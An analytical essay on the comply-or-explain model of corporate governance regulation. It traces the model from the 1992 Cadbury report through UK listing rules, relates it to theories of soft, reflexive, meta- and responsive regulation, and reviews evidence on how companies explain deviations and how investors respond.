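# Comply-or-explain in regulatory theory: flexibility, market enforcement and their critics

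## What is comply-or-explain, and why let firms depart from the rules?

Comply-or-explain is a way of regulating companies through a code whose recommendations, called provisions, are optional. Each company must state publicly whether it follows the provisions and give reasons for each deviation, meaning a provision it does not follow. The codes cover corporate governance, which is who sits on a company's board and how the board oversees the people running the business.

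The model comes from a British document, the Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992). The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up the committee in May 1991 under the businessman Sir Adrian Cadbury. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report*, they did so because investors had lost confidence after two listed companies, the wallpaper group Coloroll and the conglomerate Polly Peck, collapsed without any hint of trouble in their published accounts. The committee circulated a draft in May 1992, received over 200 written responses and issued its final report that December. Its Code of Best Practice had 19 provisions, according to Cheffins and Reddy's *Thirty Years and Done* (2022), which argues for abolishing the code's modern descendant.

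### One provision, from draft to revision

One example is the provision on the chairman and the chief executive. The chief executive runs the company, and the chairman leads the board, which is supposed to supervise the chief executive. Someone who holds both posts therefore leads the board that supervises them. The Cadbury Committee called this "a considerable concentration of power" and thought the roles should in principle be separate, but it did not rule out combining them. It asked for a clear division of responsibilities at the top and, where one person held both posts, a strong independent element on the board. Provision 9 of the 2018 UK code is stricter and recommends that companies not combine the two roles.

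The drafters of corporate governance codes are usually practitioners such as company directors, investors, lawyers and accountants. David Seidl (2006), in *Regulating Organizations Through Codes of Corporate Governance*, notes that they are unelected and base their authority on their experience and on compliance being voluntary.

Companies do have to obey a separate duty to report against the code. Germany's parliament put that duty into the Stock Corporation Act. In Britain it is in the listing rules, the conditions a company accepts in return for its place on the market. The Stock Exchange wrote the first version in 1993, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, now keeps the rules. Rule 6.6.6R(6), in the FCA's *UKLR 6 Equity shares (commercial companies)*, a chapter last updated in April 2026, requires a UK-incorporated company to say in its annual financial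 report whether it followed all the relevant provisions of the UK Corporate Governance Code throughout the year. If it did not, it must identify the provisions it departed from, give its reasons and, for provisions of a continuing kind, state how long the departure lasted. Older writing cites rule 9.8.6R, which bound only the "premium" tier of the market. The new listing rules merged the premium and standard tiers into a single category, as Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025) describes, and the duty now covers all of it.

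A company can combine the roles of chairman and chief executive without breaking the listing rules, as long as it explains why. It does break them if it leaves out the compliance statement, and the Cadbury Committee expected the stock exchange to enforce this duty like any other listing obligation, with public censure where appropriate.

A company whose chairman and chief executive are different people has almost nothing to write, but one that combines the roles has to justify doing so. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) sets out what a good explanation contains: the background, a convincing rationale for the alternative arrangement, any risks and what the board is doing about them, a date for returning to the provision (or a plain statement that there is none), and language that readers can follow. A company whose chairman has died suddenly might report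 that the chief executive has taken the chair until the spring, that a named independent director is meanwhile leading the board's review of management, and that the search for a successor began in October. Investors can check each of those facts. They couldn't check a statement such as "The board considers the arrangement to be in shareholders' best interests", yet in most countries no official would object to it.

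Investors read the statement and may do nothing, question the board, vote against a director or sell shares. Directors know this when they choose whether to follow the provision, and Seidl treats this feedback between board and shareholders as the scheme's main mechanism. The drafters also watch what companies do and revise the code. The Cadbury Committee planned for this from the start, asking its sponsors to appoint a successor by June 1995 to examine how far companies had complied and whether the code needed updating.

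The phrase "comply or explain", which the Cadbury report never used, makes a deviation sound like an offence. The Dutch code of 2003 and the South African code of 2009 therefore chose "apply or explain". Marco Becht, a professor of corporate governance, writes in the FRC's *Comply or Explain* (2012), a collection of essays for the code's twentieth anniversary, that the aim was to let companies deviate without shame, but that the effect of the new wording is debatable. A European directive of 2006 adopted "apply or depart and explain". Britain uses "apply" and "comply" for different parts of its code, which has contained both broad principles and provisions since 1998. Under the current listing rule, a company must describe how it has applied the principles, but it can depart from a provision if it explains why.

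The model still spread quickly. Becht counted versions of the Cadbury code in every EU member state and more than 60 other countries by 2012. Brian Cheffins (2024), in *Corporate Governance Regulation*, puts the number of countries with a governance code at about 100. He also cites a 2023 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which only three of 49 jurisdictions had no code, most notably the United States, and 82% used comply-or-explain. The share of jurisdictions that require or encourage separating the roles of chairman and chief executive, whether through binding rules or codes, also rose from 44% in 2014 to 76% in 2024 (OECD, 2025).

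### Why not write the provisions into law?

The Cadbury Committee expected a voluntary code with disclosure to work better than a statute. It thought a statute would set a minimum standard and boards would be more likely to comply with its letter than its spirit. The committee added that legislation would probably follow if companies ignored the code.

One reason to let firms depart from the rules is that it helps the drafters. A code committee does not have to wait for parliamentary time, as Cheffins points out, and lobbyists have less reason to fight a text that binds nobody. Revisions have been frequent in Britain, where the table in Cheffins and Reddy shows nine editions of the main code between 1998 and 2018. Drafters can also ask for more than a legislator could, because a statute has to be something every company can meet on the day it takes effect, unless it makes exceptions. The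 Cadbury Committee recommended that every listed company have an audit committee, a group of non-executive directors who deal with the accounts and the auditors, when about a third of the top 250 companies had none. Smaller companies that could not yet manage parts of the code could give their reasons instead.

Sarah Hogg, then chairman of the FRC, wrote in 2012 that British companies had audit committees long before a European directive called for them, and that these were more independent than European law was able to require. Hogg also credited the code with the near-disappearance of the combined chairman and chief executive, which was still common in 1992 but "highly unusual" twenty years later. Practice did move a long way in the direction the drafters wanted, but the FRC oversees the code and is hardly a neutral judge, and Hogg's foreword does not consider what companies would have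 done without a code. Cheffins also points out that if companies feel unable to deviate, frequent revision leaves them with a steadily changing list of demands, some of which do not suit them.

Another argument for flexibility is that companies know their own circumstances. The Cadbury Committee told them to follow the code in the light of those circumstances and to put substance before form. Seidl, drawing on one of the architects of the German code, notes that companies differ in size, ownership structure and the demands they face from foreign capital markets. Drafters could not foresee every combination of these differences. Under comply-or-explain they don't need to, and the code can stay short, because each company works out its own exceptions.

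Cheffins makes the same point in terms of law and economics, using the idea of default rules, which apply unless the parties opt out. If a rule suits most companies but not all, making it a default lets the majority do nothing and the others opt out at modest cost. Under a mandatory rule, those others would have to live with a rule that doesn't suit them or spend a great deal to get round it. A code provision is not quite a default, because a company has to act to adopt it. The reporting duty pushes companies towards adoption. A company that follows the provision need only say so in a line of its annual report, but one that departs from it must justify its choice publicly. This discourages casual opt-outs and informs shareholders about the rest.

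The Cadbury Committee was less favourable to deviation than its successors. Cheffins and Reddy observe that it discussed non-compliance as an option only for smaller companies, and told even those to aim for full compliance. By contrast, the FRC tells investors in its 2026 guidance that an explanation is evidence of better governance than ticking boxes.

The obvious weakness in the argument that companies know their own circumstances best is that the people with this knowledge are the ones the provision is meant to restrain. A chief executive who wants to remain board chair can always cite the company's special circumstances, so someone else has to judge whether the explanation is sound.

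### Investors as enforcers

In the original design, shareholders judge a firm's departures from the code. The Cadbury Committee said it was looking primarily to "market-based regulation", and described the compliance statement as "a ready-made agenda" for shareholders' dealings with boards. It placed its hopes mainly in institutions such as pension funds and insurers, which by then owned most of the shares in quoted companies. Seidl identifies two advantages of leaving the judgement to shareholders. Nobody has to build a separate enforcement agency, and the people who assess a deviation are the ones it affects.

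Shareholders can question directors and vote, or they can sell their shares, and enough selling lowers the share price, which directors care about. Seidl notes that researchers who write about this effect on price often cite a 2002 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which fund managers said they would pay an average of 14% more for a company with good governance in Europe and North America. The survey is weak support because it covers only what managers said they would pay for good governance in general, and a market may still not react to one badly explained deviation. Some people doubted the approach from the beginning. The *Financial Times* called the committee's faith in self-regulation "touchingly naïve" in May 1992, and Labour's Mo Mowlam warned of a "recipe for inactivity".

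Relying on investors to judge departures from the rules is reasonable only if companies give informative explanations, since investors cannot weigh a reason that contains no facts. Investors also have to read each company's explanation instead of counting deviations.

Shareholders also need the power and the incentive to act. The incentive can be weak because disciplining management benefits every shareholder, including those who did nothing to bring it about. Suppose a fund owns 1% of a company and would have to spend £50,000 on investigating a poor explanation and pressing the board. The fund breaks even only if its effort adds £5 million to the company's value, because the other shareholders collect 99% of the gain. Each of them has the same reason to wait for someone else to act. The FCA and the FRC acknowledged in 2019, in a passage Cheffins quotes, that some investment firms may free-ride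 in this way. Britain's main response has been another voluntary code, for investors. Free-riding matters less where a family owns most of the shares, but the family then also has most of the votes, so outside investors can do little except complain or sell their shares.

Finally, boards have to respond, either by giving a better explanation or by changing the arrangement. Shareholders elect the directors, so a large enough group can force them to act, but a small group has to rely on embarrassing them.

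### A hundred invented firms

An invented example shows how much depends on those conditions. Suppose a provision benefits 90 of 100 firms by 1 unit each and harms the other 10, the misfits, by 3 units each. A mandatory rule yields a net benefit of 90 − 30 = 60 units. Under ideal comply-or-explain, the 90 comply, the misfits deviate with good reasons, and the net benefit is 90 units.

If *k* of the 90 firms deviate for bad reasons, perhaps because the chief executive enjoys being chairman, each forgoes 1 unit and the total falls to 90 − *k*. Flexibility then beats the mandatory rule only if *k* is below 30.

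Suppose instead that investors punish every deviation, whatever the explanation. The rule is then effectively mandatory. The bad deviations stop, but the 10 misfits also comply, and the total falls back to 60.

| What happens | The 90 suited firms | The 10 misfits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory rule | +90 | −30 | 60 |
| Ideal comply-or-explain | +90 | 0 | 90 |
| 20 suited firms deviate for bad reasons | +70 | 0 | 70 |
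| 40 suited firms deviate for bad reasons | +50 | 0 | 50 |
| Investors punish every deviation | +90 | −30 | 60 |

The scheme can fail through unjustified deviation, excessive compliance, or both. If *m* of the misfits comply under pressure and *k* suited firms deviate for bad reasons without consequence, the total is 90 − *k* − 3*m*, and flexibility is better only while *k* + 3*m* is below 30. If five misfits comply, 15 bad deviations eliminate the advantage.

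The numbers are arbitrary, and the result depends on them. If the misfits lost only 1 unit each, the mandatory rule would yield 80, and comply-or-explain would lose its advantage at the tenth bad deviation. Comply-or-explain is better only while bad deviations do less total harm than a mandatory rule would have done to the misfits, so a provision that suits nearly everyone and barely hurts the rest is a poor candidate for being made optional.

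Investors help the scheme work when they can tell a good reason from a bad one and make the effort to do so. Being stricter across the board is not enough, because it lowers *k* and raises *m*. In March 2026 the FRC (2026) identified Britain's problem as excessive compliance. It said companies and investors had come to view deviations with suspicion, so companies declared full compliance even where a different arrangement would have served them better.

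## What kind of regulation is it?

Comply-or-explain combines a binding duty to report, a voluntary code and shareholders who may or may not react. Several concepts in regulatory theory describe arrangements with some of these features. Soft law consists of rules without legal force. Reflexive regulation prompts organisations to examine and correct themselves. Under meta-regulation, a public body oversees how firms regulate themselves. Under responsive regulation, an enforcer tries persuasion first and turns to sanctions if that fails.

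| Theory | Who sets the norm | Who judges conduct | What follows failure | Does comply-or-explain fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft law | Any body with enough standing, public or private | Whoever the rule concerns | No legal penalty, though reputation may suffer | The provisions do; the duty to report does not |
| Reflexive regulation | The law sets procedures, and the organisation decides what to do | Mainly the organisation itself | The law adjusts the procedures | In design, largely |
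| Meta-regulation | The firm, in pursuit of public goals | The firm, then a public body and outside groups | The public body demands changes | Only loosely, as no public body assesses the reasons |
| Responsive regulation | Usually the state | A regulator, with third parties watching | Persuasion, then heavier and heavier sanctions | Poorly |

### Soft law

The usual definition of soft law comes from Snyder's *Soft Law and Institutional Practice in the European Community* (1993), which defines it as rules of conduct that in principle have no binding legal force but may still have practical effects. Láncos (2019) calls this definition perhaps the most widely accepted and gives a longer version of it that also allows for indirect legal effects.

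The provisions of a corporate governance code fit this description, since a company that departs from one breaks no law, but the duty to report is an ordinary legal obligation, so the scheme as a whole is a hybrid. Trubek, Cottrell and Nance, in *"Soft Law," "Hard Law," and European Integration*, use that idea for fields in which hard and soft law operate together, with employment policy and fiscal policy coordination as their cases. Comply-or-explain joins the two more tightly, because the binding rule refers directly to the non-binding text. When the code's drafters add a provision, every listed company must report on it, although no legislator has voted for it.

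This gives an unelected committee some indirect legal power. In Germany, some lawyers therefore questioned whether a statute could constitutionally refer to the code. French law avoids the problem by letting companies refer to any code that representative business organisations have drafted. This is a little odd, because the best-known French code was written by bodies that represent the companies reporting against it.

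Calling the provisions soft law explains little, because the term is a catch-all for whatever looks like law but does not bind. It leaves open why a company would follow a rule it is free to ignore.

### Reflexive regulation

One possible answer is that having to give reasons makes directors think. The theory behind this dates from 1983, when the German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner distinguished three kinds of law in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law*, using contracts as an example. Under formal law, all that matters is whether the parties really made an agreement, not what the agreement does. Under substantive law, outcomes matter, so legislatures and courts set or alter the terms. Reflexive law is meant to even out the parties' bargaining power and make them take account of effects on others, but it leaves them free to agree what they like. Teubner saw something of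 this in labour law, which regulates how unions and employers bargain but mostly not what they agree.

Teubner preferred reflexive law because he saw modern society as made up of specialised systems, such as the economy, science and education, each with its own logic and too complicated for law to steer in detail. He argued that substantive programmes therefore tend either to have no effect or to work but damage the area of life they regulate, and that law does better when it is limited to organisation, procedure and the distribution of powers. For companies, that meant strengthening the "organizational conscience", by which he meant structures that force a company to deal, within its own decision-making, with conflicts it would otherwise leave to outsiders.

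Comply-or-explain resembles this kind of regulation but does not fit it exactly. The duty to report makes the board consider certain questions every year, such as why the chief executive also chairs the board, without dictating the answers. But a code contains detailed recommendations, so the board starts from somebody else's answer. Teubner also wanted companies to become sensitive to their effects on society, while a compliance statement is mainly for shareholders. He conceded that regulating by procedure fails where inequalities of power and information persist despite attempts to even them out, and a board nearly always knows more about its reasons than the shareholders who read them.

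Teubner described the theory as a hypothesis that still needed strong empirical testing. In *The Reflexive Properties of Corporate Governance Codes*, Cankar, Deakin and Simoneti (2008) tested it on a small scale in Slovenia, which had adopted a code in March 2004, two months before joining the European Union. They studied the 26 companies whose shares traded on the official market of the Ljubljana Stock Exchange at the end of May 2006, and compared their compliance declarations with those of 2004.

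Deviations had fallen sharply. In 2004, at least 40% of companies departed from each of 11 provisions, and 77% departed from the least popular one. These provisions covered matters such as publishing each director's pay, having the auditor attend the shareholders' meeting and putting the articles of association on the company's website. By 2006, no more than 35% of companies departed from any of the 11.

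The explanations had not improved in the same way. Most companies that deviated from the code either just said so or described what they did instead, without saying why. Some of the practices they described in fact complied with the code. Some passages were identical across companies, apparently copied and pasted. The declarations did improve in form, as vague statements of general support for the code disappeared and descriptions of the alternative practice became much more common. But the number that disclosed a deviation, described the alternative and justified it did not rise.

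Meanwhile, several of the code's recommendations had become law. Many companies had ignored the recommendations about websites, and an amendment to the Securities Market Act then required companies to post inside information (unpublished information that could move the share price) on their sites for at least seven days or face a heavy fine. Disclosure of each management board member's pay, a recommendation that had caused intense public debate, became compulsory in company prospectuses. The new Companies Act included audit committees as an option for most companies and a requirement for some. The compliance declaration also began as a recommendation of the code.

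The Slovenian evidence supports one part of the reflexive claim. The code gave legislators a trial run, which let them learn something from companies. Cankar and colleagues also argue that it made companies familiar with new norms, many of them European, before those norms became binding.

The evidence supports the claim about what happens inside companies much less well. If 26 boards had each examined their own circumstances, their deviations and reasons would probably have varied. The researchers instead found herding, with companies departing from much the same provisions, giving much the same explanations and increasingly just complying. The new statutes are also ironic from Teubner's point of view, because reflexive law is supposed to replace commands about results and here it prepared the way for them.

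I would not put much weight on the fall in deviations as a sign of reflection.

The researchers picked the 11 provisions because these had the highest deviation rates in 2004, so some decline was likely anyway. In 2006, over 40% of companies still departed from other provisions, such as the one on publishing announcements in English. The new statutory duties on websites and pay also overlapped with several of the 11.

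Slovenia was also a hard place for the scheme to work. The largest shareholder held on average 36.9% of a listed company in 2004, few shares changed hands, and two state-controlled funds were the biggest owners in about 44% of Slovenian companies, so explanations had few independent readers. The seven companies on the exchange's prime market, which was meant to attract international investors, complied more and explained themselves better than the rest. This fits the idea that companies do better when investors read their explanations, but seven companies are too few to confirm it, and the prime market's extra disclosure rules may also explain the difference.

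### Disclosure as the start of a dialogue

A defender of comply-or-explain can concede that it disciplines companies poorly and still think it worth having. On this view, a compliance statement is meant to open a discussion about what a provision means, whether it applies to the company and whether it is a good provision. Shareholders can then learn about the company from a deviation, and the drafters can also learn about the code. Over time, companies, investors and legislators work out together which recommendations deserve to become norms.

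The difficulty is that the law requires a company to publish its statement but doesn't require anyone to respond. If investors respond in private, other companies learn nothing from the exchange.

The argument is also hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance what would count as dialogue. Rising compliance would not count, since companies may comply because they have been persuaded or because they have given up. Better evidence would be investors replying publicly to a particular explanation and the company addressing their reply in its next statement. Another sign would be drafters citing companies' reasons when they revise a provision, and sometimes relaxing or dropping one as a result. If revisions only add demands, the drafters are probably not listening to the companies that deviate.

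Slovenia's argument over directors' pay was a public debate about a norm, so it meets part of this test. But Cankar and colleagues do not report that the reasons in companies' declarations influenced the debate, and any influence would be surprising given the declarations' poor quality. The Cadbury Committee did not plan for this kind of learning either, and did not ask its successor to study the reasons companies gave for departing from the code.

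### Meta-regulation

A public body could read companies' explanations. Colin Scott, in *A Meta-Regulatory Turn*, describes meta-regulation as the regulation of self-regulation, in which firms or professions set and apply their own standards and the state watches how they do it. In Britain, for example, a public body oversees the professional councils that run the codes and complaints procedures of the health professions.

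Christine Parker developed the most demanding version in her 2002 book, *The Open Corporation*. Her later chapter, *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker, 2021), describes self-regulation in three phases. The company first commits itself to responding to a social or legal demand, then acquires the necessary skills and knowledge, and finally builds the purpose into its ordinary way of working. People such as environmental managers and in-house lawyers do much of this work. Outsiders can influence the company at each phase, and they need to keep doing so because managers may otherwise stop at the commitment. Regulators and stakeholders then press the company to evaluate the results and improve. The state's task is to oversee the company's internal systems and hold it to account for them.

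Under comply-or-explain, firms regulate themselves, but no public body assesses how well they do it. In the original British scheme, the auditor came closest to filling that role. The Cadbury Committee wanted auditors to review the compliance statement before publication, but only the parts where they could verify compliance objectively. They would report only departures that the company had not properly disclosed. An auditor could check the number of members on an audit committee, for example, but the review did not cover whether a chief executive had a good reason to chair the board.

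The scheme does qualify under a looser definition. Scott allows for implicit oversight, in which the state only keeps the threat of legislation in the background, and he counts rules that require companies to report on their social responsibility but not to act on it. He also includes a 2005 European directive under which a trader commits a misleading practice by claiming to follow a code of conduct and then breaking a firm commitment in it. The directive sets no minimum standard for the code. Comply-or-explain is similar because the law regulates what a company says about its conduct but not the conduct itself.

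This wider usage obscures the practical problem of verification. Scott writes in *The regulatory state and beyond* that meta-regulation involves the state in trusting more but also verifying more, which takes considerable expertise. Under comply-or-explain, the state trusts companies but leaves most of the verification to shareholders.

Appointing an official to assess companies' explanations would not satisfy Parker either. She complains that others often reduce meta-regulation to dealings between one regulator and one firm, with no democratic participation. *Meta-regulation*, the Professional Standards Councils' summary of a chapter she published in 2007, makes the same demand when it says the law must recognise the rights of customers, employees and local communities. Under comply-or-explain, these groups can read a company's statement, but customers and local communities cannot vote for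 the board that issued it. Employees can vote for some board members only where the law allows it, as in Germany.

### Responsive regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite wrote *Responsive Regulation* (1992) to get past an old quarrel between people who thought companies obey only when threatened and people who thought persuasion works. Their answer was to use both, in a fixed order. They arranged the regulator's tools in an enforcement pyramid, with the gentlest and most frequently used at the bottom. In Parker's version the levels are:

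1. advice, persuasion and education
2. negotiation and settlement
3. notices, warning letters and administrative penalties
4. civil penalties
5. criminal prosecution
6. loss of the licence to operate

The regulator starts at the bottom, even with a firm that has broken the rules. If the firm repairs the harm and reforms itself, the matter ends there. If it does not, the regulator reluctantly moves up a level and keeps moving up as long as the firm resists. Once the firm cooperates, the regulator comes back down and forgives it.

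There are two reasons this should work. A firm that cares only about money can see that resistance will cost more at each level, so it has reason to cooperate early. A firm that cares about doing right is more likely to accept a punishment as fair if the regulator tried talking first. Some firms are willing but unable to comply, and the top of the pyramid exists partly to remove them from the market.

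Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public interest groups to take part. The reason, according to John Braithwaite's website, is that money will capture and corrupt regulation if third parties are not involved.

Investors have something like an enforcement pyramid of their own, since they can question a board, then vote against directors, then sell their shares. But they act separately, and an investor who has sold can no longer negotiate. This leaves open whether the state supplies the upper levels of the pyramid.

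Delisting, which removes a company's shares from the exchange, seems equivalent to losing a licence. Cankar and colleagues note that it is available in most countries as a penalty for failing to explain a deviation clearly, but is rarely used. Scott explains that such a sanction does little by itself because a regulator can use a draconian measure only for the worst breaches, so the threat is not credible for ordinary ones. A regime with nothing between a warning and the ultimate penalty has a "broken pyramid". Irish consumer law, by contrast, puts compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payments between a warning and prosecution. Delisting also hurts the shareholders it is meant to protect, because they lose the market for their shares.

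Public censure by the stock exchange partly fills the gap. Publicity can be a real sanction. Scott reports that British bodies without formal powers over the organisations they inspected, such as the prisons inspectorate, used the media to name and shame offenders. But these penalties are suited to a company that publishes no statement or a false one. A company that publishes an empty explanation has usually done enough to avoid them, so the regulator never reaches the first level.

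The other candidate is the threat of legislation, which the Cadbury Committee made openly. The committee warned in its report that if standards did not visibly rise, "a greater reliance on regulation may be inevitable". When critics doubted that a voluntary code would work, Sir Adrian Cadbury pointed to shareholder pressure and, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, to the follow-up committee and the prospect of a law if companies were not complying. The Independent reported that he accepted that legislation was likely if progress still seemed insufficient after two years.

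The threat of legislation has a serious weakness as part of an enforcement pyramid because it is aimed at all companies at once. One company's evasive explanation has almost no effect on whether parliament acts, so that company has little reason to improve it. If parliament does legislate, the law binds the companies that behaved well along with those that did not, and a company that reforms cannot earn a return to lighter regulation.

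The Cadbury Committee's threat makes more sense as part of a second pyramid in *Responsive Regulation*, which concerns the choice of regulatory technique. A government first considers doing nothing, then relying on self-regulation, and turns to more intrusive methods only if these are inadequate. The committee said that further regulation would be better directed if it enforced what leading companies had already shown to be workable.

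Slovenia turned the code's recommendations on websites into a legal duty. Legislators were responding to the number of companies that had deviated, which the code allowed, rather than to the poor quality of their explanations. Companies that expect this response have a reason to comply even with provisions that do not suit them, but no reason to write better explanations. The threat of legislation would encourage better explanations only if it depended on their quality, which would require someone in government to read them.

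## Do firms use the flexibility, and do investors judge their explanations?

For *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud read annual reports from December 1998 to June 2004 by 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350 (an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange). Those dates span the lifetime of the Combined Code, which replaced the Cadbury code. They checked eight provisions: separate people as chairman and chief executive, a senior non-executive director to whom others could take concerns, the share of non-executives on the board, their independence, notice periods of a year or less for executives, and the make-up of the nomination, remuneration and audit committees.

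This gave 10,288 observations, each showing whether one company followed one provision in one year. Companies followed the provision in 8,712 cases, or 84.7%. Average compliance rose from 76.7% at the start to 91.4% at the end, and it rose most where the Combined Code was stricter than the Cadbury code. The share of companies with a senior non-executive director went from 57% to 92%, and the share with notice periods of a year or less from 35% to 80%. The study had no comparison group of companies without a code, so the figures can't show how much of the rise would have happened without one. In the final year, 44% of companies still departed from at least one of the eight provisions.

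### What companies wrote when they deviated

Companies gave no explanation for about 17% of deviations, which breaches their binding duty to report. Yet according to Kershaw's *Corporate Law and Self-Regulation* (2015), neither the FCA nor its predecessor had ever acted against a company for failing to explain a deviation or for explaining one badly.

Arcot and colleagues divided the other explanations into specific ones, which cited checkable facts about the company, and general ones. For example, BBA and Reuters both explained why they had not named a senior non-executive director. BBA gave a specific explanation in 1998, saying that three non-executives had joined within the past year and that the new board needed time to settle before making the appointment. Reuters's 1999 explanation was general, saying only that it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present".

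For most provisions, firms gave a specific explanation for only about a fifth of their deviations. The share was highest for the provision on the senior non-executive director, at over 40%, and lowest for the one on the nomination committee, at 14%.

Even these figures overstate the quality of companies' explanations, because Arcot and colleagues did not judge whether a reason made business sense. For example, they counted a 2002 statement by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline as specific. The company gave its executive directors two years' notice instead of one, arguing that it had to compete for executives worldwide and protect its intellectual property when they left. That may be true, but longer notice also means a bigger pay-off for a dismissed executive, so a sceptical shareholder would want evidence.

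After 2001, a growing share of explanations were specific, but individual companies hardly improved theirs. Most kept the same explanation year after year and then switched to full compliance, and the companies with poor explanations switched sooner. This raises the share of specific explanations even if nobody writes a better one. For example, if ten companies deviate and two of them give specific explanations, the share is 20%. If four of the other eight start to comply, it rises to 33%.

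Companies also rarely stopped complying with a provision they had been following. If they were adjusting their governance to changing circumstances, some would have dropped a provision after a few years and said why. Arcot and colleagues found only one company that stopped complying and gave a specific reason that wasn't temporary.

### Measuring what flexibility is worth

To judge whether a provision should stay optional, Arcot and colleagues proposed dividing the number of deviations with specific explanations by the number with no explanation. The first number represents the benefit of flexibility, since these companies apparently had a good reason to deviate, and the second represents its drawback. The ratio was below 1 for the provisions on the minimum share of non-executives, the independent majority among them, and the make-up of the remuneration committee. It was well above 1 for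 those on the senior non-executive director and the audit committee.

They suggested making the first two of these provisions compulsory. Little would be lost, because about 98% and 95% of companies already followed them and the rest gave poor explanations. The benefit would also be small, since only about five to twelve of the 245 companies departed from each provision. The drafters had just tightened both provisions but left them optional.

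More basically, the ratio counts cases without weighing how much each saves or costs. Let *s* be the number of specific explanations and *u* the number of missing ones. If each justified deviation saves *h* and each unjustified one costs *b*, flexibility produces a net saving when *sh* > *ub*, or equivalently when *s*/*u* > *b*/*h*. The threshold is 1 only if *b* and *h* are equal. In the earlier example of a hundred firms, a misfit saved 3 units by deviating and a bad deviation cost 1, so flexibility would have produced a net saving at any ratio above one third.

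The measure also leaves out general explanations, which are the largest group. If 20 of 100 deviations have specific explanations, 17 have none and 63 have general ones, roughly the pattern for most provisions, the ratio of specific to missing explanations is 20/17, or about 1.2. If all 63 general explanations conceal bad reasons, the ratio becomes 20/80, or 0.25, which is too low for flexibility to meet even the lenient threshold of one third. The result therefore depends mostly on the companies that gave general explanations, whose actual reasons are unknown.

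Companies that comply against their own interests don't appear in the ratio. Arcot and colleagues accept that too many companies may be complying and that a statute could only make this worse. They reply that excessive compliance is itself a defect of the existing scheme, caused by shareholders who press for compliance and ignore explanations.

### Do investors read the reasons?

Arcot and colleagues tested whether explanations matter by comparing two portfolios of shares. One held companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations for deviating, and the other held companies whose explanations were general or missing. The first portfolio returned 5% more a year. In a related analysis, Arcot and Bruno compared companies of similar size and similar ratio of book to market value, and the gap exceeded 12% a year. Compliance alone made no significant difference to returns, and companies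 that deviated with specific explanations did about as well as those that complied.

They took the large, persistent gap as a sign that few investors were paying attention. If investors had read the explanations on publication and treated a poor one as a warning, they would have sold the shares at once. The price would have fallen then, and later returns would have been ordinary.

A footnote weakens this considerably. Arcot and Bruno did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a while and of falling shares to keep falling, and they note there that differences in momentum between the groups were probably significant. The period is also short and includes the technology boom and its collapse. Even a real gap would not show that better explanations raise returns, since well-run companies may write better reports. The stronger evidence of investor inattention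 is that companies repeated the same empty sentences for years, apparently without consequence.

The supermarket group Morrison, an extreme case, departed from six of the eight provisions. It had no non-executive directors, no audit committee and no formal remuneration committee, and in its 2004 report it said only that the directors were "mindful" of the code and reviewed the situation regularly. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company was doing well, and until July 2004 its shares kept pace with the market.

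That month, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Three more followed quickly. Under pressure from shareholders, the company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. The chief executive resigned, and Sir Ken Morrison gave up his operational duties. In the year to July 2005 the shares did almost 40% worse than the FTSE 100.

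Morrison's shareholders acted only after the losses, and then asked for compliance instead of a better explanation. This is only one company, and its shareholders may reasonably have stayed silent earlier because the business was successful. But in that case they were judging its results rather than its reasons for not complying. Sanderson, Seidl and Roberts (2013), in *The Limits of Flexible Regulation*, likewise observe that investors may accept an explanation from a profitable company and reject the same one from a company making losses. Investors then enforce a code meant to prevent failures only once a company is in trouble.

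### Box-ticking by boards

Sanderson and colleagues held 48 interviews at large listed companies in Britain and Germany. Most interviewees were company secretaries or in-house lawyers, and most of the rest were directors. In both countries, interviewees felt pressure to follow every provision. One in Britain thought a company might get away with a trivial lapse, such as forgetting to hold a meeting of the non-executives without the chairman, but regarded the rest as "pretty hard law". A German interviewee said the principle had turned into "comply and don't bother us with explanations".

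Compliance of this kind can also be a formality. The German code asked companies to set an age limit for directors, and one sceptical interviewee suggested 99. A company that set this limit would defeat the provision's purpose but still comply with it, so it would not have to explain anything.

Sanderson and colleagues identified several conditions under which companies use a flexible code properly. Someone powerful has to monitor them, as large institutional investors can in Britain. Companies also need to be familiar with regulation that isn't law, and to have a real part in writing and revising the code. British interviewees mostly saw their code as a summary of what good companies already did, and one had found its drafters easy to reach. Several of the Germans saw theirs as an imposition by outsiders, and some could not see the point of a rule that was not a law. At one company where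 a family held the majority, the supervisory board spent five minutes a year on the compliance statement.

These views come from people whom the code regulates, and who have an interest in calling its critics unreasonable. Companies could also resist the pressure, since only just over half of the 30 largest British companies and 40% of the 30 largest German ones followed every provision. But they deviated from few provisions. Kershaw cites earlier work by the same three researchers in which the 80 largest British companies in the sample departed from an average of 0.96 of 48 provisions.

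### Box-ticking by investors

British interviewees complained about rating agencies and about proxy advisers, which advise investors how to vote. One described departments full of box-tickers who were "incapable of reading the explanation and applying it". Kershaw argues that investors have good reasons to favour compliance whatever the explanation, so such behaviour need not be due to stupidity.

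The easiest policy for a fund manager is to expect every company to comply. Studying a company's reasons for deviating takes time, and any benefit is uncertain and distant. The manager could pay a governance adviser to do the work, but advisers get more business when everyone takes compliance seriously. Politicians and pension trustees also complain that fund managers are passive owners, and objecting loudly to a deviation is an easy way to look active. Kershaw's example is Marks & Spencer, which decided in 2008 to combine the roles of chairman and chief executive. Investors accused the retailer of being "in breach" of the code, as if the provision were binding.

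Non-executive directors have the most to lose from such a row, because their income depends on other companies inviting them onto their boards. They may lose nothing by following a provision they consider pointless, but defending a deviation in public may damage their reputation.

Kershaw expects investors to attack deviations most readily at large, well-known companies. That fits Marks & Spencer but not Morrison, which was also well known and went years without non-executive directors. Investors may well ignore many deviations while profits are good and attack others without reading the reasons. In the hundred-firm example, this would produce both unjustified deviation and excessive compliance.

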